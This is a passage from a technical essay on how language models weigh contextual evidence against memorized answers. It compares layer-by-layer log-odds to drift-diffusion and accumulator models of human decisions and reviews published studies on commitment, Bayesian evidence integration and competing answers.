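The path is harder to establish, because the lens can miss evidence that isn't yet in the output format. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* that the directions along which states vary most rotate gradually from layer to layer in GPT-2. So evidence for Beirut might be present at layer 12 but not become readable until layer 20.

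The choice of readout can reverse a conclusion about depth. In *Probing for Reading Times* (2026), logit lens predictions matched human reading best at later layers, while the same models' raw states matched it best at earlier layers. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis with a tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, wherever a trained one was available. The results were qualitatively similar, which makes their overall pattern more credible, but showing that evidence arrives at one particular layer still requires an intervention.

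### Where the variation comes from

A forward pass lacks the diffusion model's moment-to-moment noise, so Kumaran and colleagues had to create variation by making many images with the same amount of relevant evidence but different irrelevant details.

For conflict items, the variation comes from which fact the question is about, how the question is worded, and how the program picks the final token. If the final log-odds of the context answer over the memorized answer are −0.5 and the program samples in proportion to the model's probabilities, it picks the context answer in 38 percent of the cases where it picks one of the two. This randomness enters only after the last layer, so it can't affect the layers before it.

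That makes the linear ballistic accumulator a closer fit than a noisy diffusion model. The resemblance is limited, though, because evidence in the accumulator grows at a constant rate, and there is no reason for thirty layers with different weights to produce constant growth.

When a model writes out its reasoning, each sampled token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a single token can change the rest of the reasoning. Sampling therefore adds noise during the decision, which makes a noisy diffusion process a more plausible description of decisions made across written tokens than of those made across layers.

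### A deadline instead of a boundary

A standard transformer runs every layer for every token, however easy the question, though early-exit and looped models are exceptions. Hu and colleagues define "time to decision" as the layer from which the log-odds favor the correct answer through the last layer. This is a useful summary, but it isn't a response time, because the model doesn't stop at that layer and you can identify it only after the pass is over.

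This resembles a person who has to answer at a deadline, so the formula from the house example applies, and the context answer wins with probability $P = \Phi\big((x_0+vT)/(s\sqrt{T})\big)$. If the learned answer gets the head start used in that example ($x_0 = -0.5$, $v = 1$, $s = 1$), $P$ is 31 percent at $T = 0.25$, 69 percent at $T = 1$ and 96 percent at $T = 4$.

The improvement from 69 to 96 percent depends on noise that averages out over time. If the noise is between items instead, as in a forward pass, each item has its own fixed drift. When these drifts have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and there is no other noise, the denominator becomes $T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$. Psychologists often include variation between items as well as noise over time. For example, the diffusion model in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) draws a new drift for each trial.

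| Deadline $T$ | Noise at every moment | Different drift for each item |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 31% | 16% |
| 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 4 | 96% | 81% |

The last column never rises above 84 percent, however late the deadline, because the drift points toward the learned answer on 16 percent of the items. Extra time only worsens the results on those items. So even if depth worked exactly like time, more depth would help only where the context already has more influence than the weights.

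An experimenter also can't vary $T$ alone by comparing models of different depths. A 32-layer model has different weights from a 16-layer model and usually more knowledge, so its starting point and drift differ too.

The table sets out how far each part of the analogy carries over.

| Part of the model | Within one forward pass | Across written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Layers, each with different weights | Tokens, each from a pass through the same weights |
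| Evidence | Log-odds at each layer, if the lens can read them | Log-odds if the model had to answer now |
| Starting point | Log-odds before the context has any effect, often where the lens is least reliable | Log-odds before the first written token |
| Drift | Change per layer, with no reason to be constant | Change per token, which depends on what the model has just written |
| Noise | None within a pass, only variation between items and wordings | Token sampling, which affects later passes |
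| Boundary | None, since the last layer acts as a deadline | The model can stop by itself, but not necessarily at a fixed level of evidence |
| Response time | The same number of layers for every question | The number of tokens written |

### What it takes to show commitment

A transformer has no boundary, so nothing in its architecture marks the moment of decision. A model may still reach a layer beyond which new information makes no difference, and finding this commitment point takes an intervention. The experimenter starts with a conflict item on which the note about Beirut does change the answer. For every layer $\ell$, the experimenter keeps the note's information out of the question's tokens before $\ell$, lets it in from $\ell$ onward, and records the answer. The commitment point is the earliest layer from which letting the information in no longer changes the answer. *Slow to See,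 Slow to Suppress* uses a movable cutoff that comes close to this procedure.

Whether a model counts as committed to an answer depends on what information the experimenter delivers and how. Overwriting the final position's state just before the output step can produce any answer, so a test that allows this would never find a model committed. The useful test is whether information that arrives by the model's normal routes still affects the answer.

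An answer may be readable at an early layer with high confidence before the model is committed to it. The lens might show log-odds of −6, favoring Cairo, at layer 12, but if the note adds 9 at layer 18, the model answers Beirut. If the log-odds are only −0.1 at layer 29 but no remaining head reads the note, the model is committed to Cairo despite being barely confident in it.

Research on written reasoning uses "commitment" in other senses. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer questions such as whether a sum is even, with the verdict on the last line. They define commitment time as the first token from which the log-odds favor the eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of about 88 percent) and never switch before the verdict appears. On average, it came 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict in their main tests. This measures stable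 confidence, but the model received no new evidence along the way, so it can't show whether new evidence would have mattered. When the researchers edited the model's internal state to shift the log-odds, the written answer did not reliably change.

In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) define commitment as the probability that the model would be right if it had to answer immediately. One of their experiments shows that this immediate answer can be misleading. At 90 points where a small DeepSeek reasoning model already had the correct answer, they inserted a sentence that claimed to have found an error and gave a wrong answer. The model was then correct only 32.2 percent of the time when forced to answer right away, but 93.6 percent of the time when allowed to continue, compared with 94.4 percent without the inserted sentence. The model hadn't committed to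 the wrong answer, even though it often gave it when forced to respond. It is less clear whether the model had committed to the right answer, because a good argument might have changed its final answer where a bare false claim did not.

### Four ways for the context to lose

When a model answers Cairo despite the note, the context may have begun to affect the answer late, had only a weak effect, faced a strong initial bias toward Cairo, or arrived after the last layer that could use it. We can't tell which of these happened from the final answer, but interventions might help us find out, as a made-up model with 30 layers illustrates.

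In the normal case, the log-odds start at −2 and the note adds 0.2 per layer after layer 10, so they end at +2 and the model answers Beirut. The table changes one thing at a time. In the last row, a single head at layer 20 would add 4 to the log-odds if the note's information had reached the question by then, but it arrives at layer 21.

| What goes wrong | Start | Note arrives | Effect per layer | Final log-odds | Note arrives 4 layers earlier | Note twice as strong |
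|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late start | −2 | 22 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Weak drift | −2 | 10 | 0.08 | −0.4 | −0.08 | +1.2 |
| Biased start | −4.4 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +3.6 |
| Passed deadline | −2 | 21 | none | −2 | +2 | −2 |

A passed deadline is the easiest to recognize. The note's information is present in the state, but doubling it does nothing, while moving it a few layers earlier gives it its full effect. If the drift is weak, doubling the information works and moving it barely helps. Moving it earlier has similar effects on a late start and a biased start, so telling them apart requires measuring the log-odds before the note has any effect. With a biased start, the log-odds already lean unusually far toward Cairo at that point, and canceling the lean should restore the normal answer. If the lean keeps growing in a matched prompt without the note, the weights are pushing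 steadily toward Cairo rather than giving it a head start.

Moving the note earlier also tests a pure strength account, but only if the note keeps its strength. A state copied from layer 22 into layer 18 may be in a format that layer 18 can't use, which would make the earlier note weaker. A fair test should therefore check that the moved information is still usable at the earlier layer.

### Models fitted to language-model data

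No published study appears to have fitted a diffusion model with boundaries, or a linear ballistic accumulator, to layer-by-layer or token-by-token data from a language model, though a few come close.

Sarfati and colleagues come closest to showing that layers can play the role of time. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token pieces, ran them through GPT-2, and followed the state at the last token through all 24 layers. The same rotation and stretch for every piece predicted most of the movement. What remained looked like Gaussian noise whose variance grew by about 20 percent per layer. The pattern held in Llama and Mistral models, apart from anomalies in the first layers and, in most of these models, at the last one. It did not hold in a GPT-2 with random weights, so training produces it.

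The drift in this model carries all text along a similar path, and even random tokens follow nearly the same one, so it doesn't represent evidence for an answer. The model also has no competing answers and no boundary. Its noise stands for what the researchers leave out by describing a state without its prompt. A good fit of a drift-plus-noise equation is therefore weak evidence that a transformer is weighing alternatives. The same caution applies to *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which fits a drift-diffusion system with four switching regimes to the states of eight models, sentence by sentence.

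In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) measure time in tokens and treat each response as a race between right and wrong answers. They collected ten responses to each of 2,787 mathematics problems from each of ten model setups. When asked for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, one model gave the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens in one attempt and a wrong answer, 353, after 3,032 tokens in another. In a third, it reached the 4,096-token limit before answering.

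For each outcome, Jiang and colleagues estimate a hazard, the rate at which unfinished responses end in that outcome. The hazard of a correct answer rose early and then fell in every setup, and in several the hazard of a wrong answer eventually overtook it. These curves could come from accumulators racing toward thresholds, or from a model that finishes easy problems quickly and guesses at the hard ones, because the hazards describe when responses end and not what builds up beforehand.

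*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) borrows more from psychology. People and models sampled buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then had to name the one biased toward red. The model fitted to their choices adds up evidence with a memory parameter that can favor recent rounds, like a leaky accumulator, or early ones. It predicted held-out choices better than a simple baseline for all 38 agents, and the successful agents weighted the rounds almost equally. In one game, the evidence switched from favoring button C to favoring button A around round 11. With little reasoning, gpt-oss-20b's internal states stayed near those typical of choosing C, but with more reasoning they moved to those typical of choosing A. The fits use only choices, so they lack the response times that psychologists use to tell a head start from a steady pull.

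Unequal weights can also arise without a leaking total. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, showed models one letter per turn and asked which of two letters had appeared more often. Direct answers depended mostly on the last few letters, but when the models reasoned before answering, the weights were nearly even. In the examples of reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models went back over the letters and wrote down counts. It therefore seems more likely that the models had never formed a total than that they had formed one and it had leaked away. Xue and colleagues warn that their weights describe how the input affects the answer and do not estimate an internal accumulator.

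Another approach is to build an accumulator into the model. *Thinker-DDM*, by Na, Wang and colleagues, does this for machine translation, and *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* does it for vision. In the vision model, a seven-layer network takes an image and outputs a drift rate for each of four possible responses. A linear ballistic accumulator then turns the drift rates into a choice and a response time. The researchers fitted both parts together, separately for each of 75 people who had played thousands of rounds of a flanker game with birds flying in four directions. The correlation between the fitted models and the players was 0.99 for average response times and 0.77 for the slowing caused by conflicting birds.

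Response time in this network comes only from the accumulator, which starts after all seven layers have finished, even though a simple classifier could read the target's direction almost perfectly by layer 4. People made more errors when they responded quickly to conflicting birds, but the fitted models made fewer. The researchers suggest that the network differs because it sets its drift rates once per image, whereas a person's view of the birds keeps changing during the decision. A transformer's log-odds can change from layer to layer, so it could in principle favor the wrong answer in early layers and the right one in later layers.

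## How much contextual evidence outweighs a learned answer

If only strength matters, a model's answer depends on a sum. The learned answer starts with an advantage, each relevant statement in the prompt reduces it, and the context answer wins once the advantage is gone. Bayes' rule gives the ideal version of this sum:

$$\log\frac{P(C\mid e_1\dots e_n)}{P(L\mid e_1\dots e_n)} = \log\frac{P(C)}{P(L)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(e_i\mid C)}{P(e_i\mid L)}$$

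Here $C$ means the context answer is true, $L$ means the learned answer is true, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the statements in the prompt. This is the urn formula with statements in place of balls.

Suppose a model treats Cairo as 99 times as likely as Beirut to be Egypt's capital, and each statement in favor of Beirut is three times as likely to appear if Beirut is the capital than if Cairo is. The log-odds for Beirut start at −4.60, and each statement adds 1.10. After four statements they reach −0.20, so Cairo still leads by 99 to 81. The fifth statement puts Beirut ahead by 243 to 99, giving it a probability of 71 percent.

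This works only if the statements are independent. If five websites copied one press release, the last four add almost nothing, because they would repeat the claim whether or not the release was right. If a prankster would have written the note about Beirut whether or not it was true, the note has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds zero, however confident it sounds.

### Why the published rates disagree

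Studies of how often models follow the prompt have produced very different numbers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* contrasts two of these studies. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped the correct name in a passage for a wrong one, and models kept their learned answer about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the wrong answer, and models followed the passages about 96 percent of the time.

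A likely reason is that swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage unchanged. An article edited to call Beirut the capital of Egypt may still describe the Nile flowing through the city, which is evidence for Cairo. A passage written from scratch to support Beirut would not contain such details. Fouilhé and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced a one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens. The probability of the context answer rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points and a range of 1 to 57.

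Two other findings also seem to conflict. When Chen and colleagues (2022) gave models 50 to 100 retrieved passages, the models fell back on memorized answers less than 3.6 percent of the time. But when passages contradict one another, models tend to favor the one that matches what they learned, which researchers call confirmation bias.

The log-odds rule can accommodate both. Many passages for one answer add many terms to the sum. One equally strong passage on each side adds two terms that cancel, leaving the prior of 99 to 1. Even a perfect Bayesian would then side with the passage that matches its memory. The model would be biased if it gave that passage more weight than it deserved, but the preference alone doesn't show this.

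*Three Regimes* instead sorts the experiments into three situations. In the first, the model sees a single document, and its answer depends mostly on the document's quality. In the second, the learned answer is also made explicit, for instance because the model has just given it, and the final answer depends mostly on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the task specifies which source to use.

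The framework's author tested it on five models with 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, grouped by how many Wikipedia page views the subject gets. The conflicting document was always one assertive false sentence. The table shows how often each model gave the answer in that sentence. (The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions.)

| Model | Document alone | Prompt quotes the model's earlier answer | Model answers first, then sees the document | Instruction to use its own knowledge |
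|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 94% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 97% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 80% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 70% | 73% | 51% |

When the models had answered first, fame made a large difference for four of the five. Claude followed the false sentence on 95 percent of the obscure subjects and 72 percent of the famous ones, and Llama on 85 and 54 percent. Gemini hardly changed. (DeepSeek's low 53 percent partly reflects hedging, since about a quarter of its replies chose neither answer.)

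I don't think these results require separate regimes. The model's first answer is part of the prompt, so it could count as one more statement supporting the learned answer. The follow-up message also began with a statement that a new source disagreed, which the document-alone prompt lacked. Because every document was a single assertive sentence, the experiment did not test the explanation for the gap between 47 and 96 percent. The framework is still useful as a warning against comparing rates from prompts that differ in so many ways.

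The last column is harder to treat as evidence, because an instruction to ignore a document gives no information about who directed a film. It changes how much weight the document gets, much as the instruction to name the ink color in the Stroop task changes how much weight the word gets. In both cases, the source to be ignored still has some effect. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, Claude followed the false sentence on 12 percent of obscure subjects and none of the famous ones, while Llama followed it on 56 percent of obscure subjects and 27 percent of famous ones.

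### Where models depart from the rule

The clearest departures come from irrelevant text. A paragraph about plant cells is equally likely whether the capital of Egypt is Cairo or Beirut, so it should not affect which answer the model gives. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of such text between the false claim and the question, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the context answer 93 percent of the time, up from 29 percent. In other model families, the same text often lowered that rate, by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral-3 models.

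Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, also has no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, it lowered the rate of learned answers by 10 points in the Qwen3 models and raised it by 41 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. A prior of 99 to 1 for a fact in one model can therefore be different in another, even within the same family.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much weight models give their own prior. They first recorded the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers to an arithmetic problem. Then they added a message with a wrong answer, such as a calculator reporting 137 for 4 × 28 + 15 (the correct answer is 127), and recorded the probabilities again. With $\Lambda$ as the log-odds of the suggested answer over the correct one, the results roughly followed

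$$\Lambda_{\text{after}} = w\,\Lambda_{\text{before}} + \varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the effect of the message. Under Bayes' rule $w$ would be 1, but it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models that Kawada and Kellis tested on arithmetic. It was always lower when the wrong answer came from a tool than when a user suggested it. One model, Gemma-4-E4B, kept 60 percent of its prior log-odds against a user and none against a tool.

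The part of the prior that survives influences the answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65 percent of the time when someone suggested it, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6 percent of the time. So whether a model follows the prompt depends on how likely it already was to give the prompt's answer and how strongly it favors the learned one.

Discounting the prior makes a learned answer much easier to overturn. If $w$ is 0.4 and each message about Beirut still contributes 1.10, the log-odds go from −4.60 to −0.74 after one message and +0.80 after two, assuming that the discount applies again with each message. Two statements then do the work of five. But the total also levels off at 1.83, or about 6 to 1 for Beirut, no matter how many messages follow, whereas ten statements would give 596 to 1 under Bayes' rule. (The messages in the experiment were far stronger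 than this. They contributed between 7 and 36, which helps explain why models so often adopted the wrong number.)

Applying the discount at every step has the same effect as the leak in Usher and McClelland's accumulator, so later evidence should count for more. Kawada and Kellis checked this with pairs of messages and found that the later message had more influence. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had, and an exact repeat added much less than a distinct message. A simple leak would not explain the result for exact repeats, but it follows from the independence condition, because a copy is not new evidence.

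Discounting old evidence makes sense if the facts may have changed. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) describes a log-odds tracker for a hidden state that can change between observations. An extra step can shrink the earlier odds before each update. A country may move its capital, so the same reasoning could apply to Egypt. The answer to 4 × 28 + 15 never changes, so a discount there makes sense only if the model started out overconfident. Kawada and Kellis found similar weights in word problems, logic puzzles and physics, but did not measure them for recalled facts like capitals.

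Models also have trouble accounting for how much evidence supports a belief. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models the results of 64 coin tosses, either listed one by one or summarized as two counts. They then added 16 tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. The more weight a model gives the first 64 tosses, the less its estimate should move, so the size of the movement shows how many tosses the model effectively counts the earlier evidence as.

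An ideal observer would count the old evidence as 64 tosses, whether the tosses were written out or summarized. The nine models gave the written-out tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary the weight of 9 to 151, depending on the model and how the researchers phrased the question. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. Even when the two forms produced the same estimate, the next 16 tosses usually moved one estimate much further than the other, so a model's current answer alone doesn't show how hard its belief will be to change.

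Li and colleagues propose that the models estimate their evidence again from the text each time instead of keeping a tally. Three of the models wrote down the counts when they could reason before answering. The 64 tosses were then worth 58 to 67, whether listed in full or summarized, and when a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 weighed both forms at close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55 to 73 percent of the weight of the full list. The replies of these proprietary models cannot show whether hidden reasoning produced the weights, and users cannot switch off Opus 5.5's reasoning step.

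### Evidence as a stream of samples

A prompt with many examples is similar to a series of draws from an urn. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, filled prompts with up to 128 questions and answers in the style of a certain personality, such as a narcissist. They then measured the probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer a new question in the same style. The probability barely moved at first, then rose steeply and leveled off. The researchers describe this with

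$$\Lambda = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $b$ is the prior log-odds, $\gamma$ is the strength of the first example, and $\alpha$ controls how quickly further examples lose value. With $\alpha = 0$, every example adds the same amount, as in the Egypt calculation. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the other values stay the same ($b = -4.60$, $\gamma = 1.10$), overturning the prior takes 18 examples instead of 5.

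Log-odds that grow smoothly can produce this steep rise in probability. Raising the log-odds from −1 to +1, across the crossover, raises the probability from 27 to 73 percent, while an equal increase from −5 to −3 raises it only from 0.7 to 4.7 percent. A sudden change in a model's answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has crossed an internal boundary.

Across five personalities, the fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with probabilities that the researchers had left out of the fit. It also predicted how many examples it would take to reach the crossover, with a correlation of 0.97. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, shifted the log-odds by roughly the same amount regardless of the number of examples, which corresponds to a head start in the diffusion model.

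Bigelow and colleagues' formula describes averages over many prompts. All the examples in a prompt supported the same personality, so the results can't show whether their order matters. In both this formula and Kawada and Kellis's equation, each additional piece of agreeing evidence adds less than the one before. But over a long prompt, the total keeps growing in the formula and levels off in the equation. Kawada and Kellis tested only pairs of messages, so their data don't show how a longer series would behave.

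The letter-counting task that Xue and colleagues gave to seven models does test order. In the main condition, the models saw 40 letters, about 22 of one kind and 18 of the other. The researchers fitted an integration kernel, a set of weights showing how much a letter at each position shifted the final preference:

$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{40} w_i\,x_i$$

Here $y$ is the difference between the model's final scores for the two letters, and $x_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which letter appears at position $i$. Since every letter counts equally, the weights $w_i$ should all be the same.

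Direct answers gave heavy weight to the last letters (recency), with a small peak at the first ones (primacy) and little weight in between. The models did about as well as an uninformed guess, or worse. They did even worse on longer sequences, although the difference between the counts was larger, which would have made those sequences easier for a model keeping a true running total.

Reasoning evened out the weights, but when the model answered, its attention to the original letters was still concentrated on the first and last ones. In the examples Xue and colleagues examined, some of its attention also went to the written counts. This fits Li and colleagues' coin results, where writing the counts restored the proper weight of the evidence. Neither experiment rules out a hidden total that the direct answers failed to use.

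Practice with feedback did not fix the direct answers. The models played ten games in one conversation and were told after each whether their answer was correct. Over those games, they relied more on the last letters and became more confident, but gave the correct answer less probability. The largest of these models uses only 12 billion parameters per token, so the strongest current systems may do better.

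In the button game that Guiomar and colleagues gave to people and models, some of the weaker models favored recent evidence and others favored early evidence. If their memory parameter, $\beta$, is positive, evidence from $k$ rounds ago keeps a share $e^{-\beta k}$ of its weight, so at $\beta = 0.1$ a result from ten rounds ago counts for 37 percent as much as the latest one. A negative $\beta$ gives early rounds more weight. Because the bias went both ways in this game, recency in the letter task may depend on the task's format as well as on the models.

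People chose the right button in about 61 percent of games, compared with 68 percent for an optimal player. In the eight models tested with both little and extended reasoning, extended reasoning moved $\beta$ closer to zero. It cut the loss from poor use of the evidence by 10.9 percentage points, but the loss from poor choice of buttons by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, models used the evidence they had at least as well as people on average, but were worse at choosing what to sample.

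These order effects are evidence against the simplest strength account, in which each statement has a fixed weight regardless of position. But they do not show that layer time matters, because a model could give the last letter extra weight at the same layer where it processes all the others.

### Equal accuracy, different rules

A prompt may repeat an outdated value many times before giving the new one once. Whether a model treats repetition as evidence for or against a value depends on its training, and the training data may not clearly favor either interpretation.

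Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million parameters on artificial documents that assign values to items. Each document repeats an item's old value 3 to 16 times, replaces it once with a new value, and ends with a question about the current value. The correct answer is the most recent value, but it is also always the rarest, so a model can get every training document right by picking either the latest value or the rarest one.

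All 75 training runs reached at least 99.9 percent accuracy. To find out which cue a model relied on, Liao and Liang changed all but one copy of the old value to the new value. The new value was still the most recent, so the correct answer stayed the same, but the old value was now the rare one. If the edit shifts the log-odds toward the old value, the model is using rarity.

The 75 runs covered 25 combinations of document settings, each trained with three random seeds. In 13 of the 25 combinations, the share of documents that shifted toward the old value differed by more than 30 percentage points between seeds. In the most extreme case, the shares were 10, 48 and 98 percent. Someone who saw only one of those three runs could have drawn a confident conclusion about the data that another seed would have reversed. On average, more repetition in training made reliance on rarity more common,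 at least up to 12 copies.

The models varied much less in when they learned to look up the queried item. At first they used a shortcut, copying whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end of the document. They then formed a circuit that finds the right item. It formed before step 1,000 of training when the old value appeared 16 times, but only near step 6,000 when that value appeared 3 times. This order held across seeds. Tests run before the circuit formed were misleading, because in 32 of the 75 runs the cue the model appeared to use later reversed while accuracy stayed the same.

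Timing in this experiment means the number of weight updates a model needs during training before it can resolve such conflicts at all. The experiment does not show at which layer of a trained model the old and new values begin to compete.

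## How competing answers rise and fall across layers

Many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before the correct answer, Springfield. Hu and colleagues used questions like this to look for competition between answers inside a model. They tested 18 base language models, three sizes from each of six families, with between 124 million and 405 billion parameters. They also tested two vision models.

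In five of the six domains, they compared items that have a tempting wrong answer with items that don't.

| Domain | Item with a tempting wrong answer | Comparison item |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, recalled | Illinois: Springfield, not Chicago | France: Paris, not Marseille |
| Capitals, with both cities offered | Same as above | Same as above |
| Animals | A whale is a mammal, not a fish | A salmon is a fish, not a mammal |
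| Gender cues | The carpenter is somebody's grandmother, so a woman | The carpenter is somebody's grandfather, so a man |
| Syllogisms | The logic contradicts what people believe | Logic and belief agree, or the words are nonsense |
| Distorted images | None (used only for comparison with people) | None |

At each layer $\ell$, the logit lens gives the log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one, $\Lambda_\ell$. If the model has $L$ layers and $m$ is the lowest value of $\Lambda_\ell$ at any of them, the two main measures are

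$$\text{change of mind} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m \ge 0\\ \min(0,\Lambda_L) - m & \text{if } m < 0\end{cases}$$

$$\text{time to decision} = \min\{\ell : \Lambda_k \ge 0 \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

Change of mind is how far the log-odds rise from their lowest point, counting only the part of the rise below zero. Time to decision is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead, or $L$ if the model ends up favoring the wrong answer. (The paper prints "max" in the second formula, which would always give the last layer, but its description fits "min".) Some invented values for a five-layer model show how the measures behave.

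| Pattern | Log-odds at layers 1 to 5 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right throughout | 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Late reversal | −1, −3, −1, 1, 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Incomplete recovery | −1, −3, −3, −2, −1 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong throughout | −1, −2, −3, −4, −5 | 0 | 5 |

On the capital-city items, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model switched from favoring tempting cities like Chicago in its middle layers to favoring the real capitals in its later layers. GPT-2, the smallest model, consistently favored the tempting city, while Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, consistently favored the capital. On the comparison items, all three models favored the capital throughout.

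Change of mind tended to be highest in mid-size models, whether or not the item had a tempting wrong answer. The largest models settled on an answer earliest, and a tempting answer delayed them less. Differences in how strongly the models learned the correct answer could alone produce this pattern. Springfield may be too weak in a small model to ever overtake Chicago, and so strong in a very large one that Chicago never leads. A reversal would then be visible only in models where the two answers are close in strength.

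### When the prompt contradicts the prior

Both answers to the Illinois question come from the weights, so the capitals don't test a conflict between prompt and memory. The gender cues come much closer to testing one, because "grandmother" in the prompt contradicts what the model has learned about carpenters. The syllogisms are similar, since the prompt includes an instruction to assume the premises are true even when the conclusion sounds false. In these two domains, change of mind was no higher for the conflicting items.

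This counts against a simple timing account in which the model favors the learned answer early on and the prompt then overrides it. Under that account, a prompt that contradicts the prior should produce a deeper dip before the recovery than one that agrees with it.

Time to decision generally rose in these domains, but this isn't clear evidence of a delay, because a wrong answer is given the maximum value, as in the last two rows of the table above. If models get more of the conflicting items wrong, as a pure strength account predicts, the average rises even though no correct answer has arrived later. An average over only the items that a model answers correctly would be more informative.

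### Predicting how people respond

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the layer measures help predict human behavior. They logged every keystroke as 56 people typed the capitals, and they had 41 people choose between two cities. For the animals, syllogisms and images, they used existing data, including the mouse movements of 108 people who sorted animals into categories.

A layer measure could predict response times just because it correlates with the model's final confidence. The researchers therefore started with a regression that included four measures of the final output (such as its entropy and the log-odds) and all their interactions, then added one layer measure at a time. In many cases this improved the prediction. The same was true for the vision models, and when the starting regression used measures from the middle layer instead of the last.

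The improvement was far from universal, and many combinations of model, measure and behavior explained almost none of the variance. Larger models were better predictors on syllogisms and on choosing between two cities, but worse on animals.

These results show that some questions are hard for both people and models, and that the path through the layers contains information about difficulty that the final output lacks. They don't show that a model reaches its answer the way a person does. The comparison also left out the gender cues, the domain closest to a conflict between prompt and prior, because there were no human data for them.

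### Common words in early layers

Chicago might lead in the middle layers simply because it is probably a more common word than Springfield. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* reports that in Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 percent of the first layer's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Almost 80 percent of those early predictions changed by the last layer.

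If a milder version of this lean toward common words applies to rarer words, it would explain the exception in the results of Hu and colleagues. The tempting answer "Chicago" is probably a more common word than "Springfield", and "fish" is perhaps more common than "mammal". For the gender cues and syllogisms, both kinds of item use the same two answer words, so a lean toward the more common one would raise change of mind about equally in both. A test would need capitals and rival cities whose names are equally common.

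A better lens would not necessarily remove this problem. The researchers behind the Pythia result used the tuned lens, which, as *The Depth of a Prediction* writes it, reads the state $h_\ell$ as

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

where LN and $W_U$ are the model's own final normalization and output matrix. The correction $A_\ell$, $b_\ell$ comes from training the lens to match the model's final output. If both are zero, this is the ordinary logit lens. To check for bias, the researchers trained lenses that learned from the most frequent token a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early guesses. So the lean seems to be in the model's states and not only in the lens.

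*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) prefers the logit lens because it shows how close a state is to one from which the answer can be read directly, while the tuned lens estimates what the state will become after further processing. The logit lens can therefore detect an answer too late. The tuned lens could detect it too early, because its correction might learn that states about Illinois usually end in Springfield and show Springfield before the model has computed it. Hu and colleagues plot a comparison of how well each lens predicts human behavior, which doesn't show when each answer appears.

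According to the tuned lens, the options in a multiple-choice question (A, B, C and D, say) rise to the top in the first half of the network, and the model chooses among them in the second half. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* supports this with an experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. The researchers took the state at the final position while the model judged the sentiment of a sentence, and copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The switch came at about the layer the lens had indicated.

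This is evidence that the model had committed to a set of possible answers, but not to one answer within it. After the switch, the later layers no longer replaced the wrong set with the right one, even though the question was still in the prompt. The choice within the set remained unsettled for much longer. For sentiment, the average readout favored "positive" all the way to the last layer.

In the same study, correct one-token answers to factual questions first reached the top of the readout around layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. When an answer took several tokens, its first token appeared only around layer 25. So a learned answer doesn't seem to be in place from the first layer, with a head start over the prompt's answer. The model has to retrieve it, which takes much of the network's depth.

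### Memory heads and context heads

The lens shows where an answer becomes readable, but not which parts of the model produced it. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the two answers in older models, mainly GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They told the models that the capital of France is Rome, then asked for the capital.

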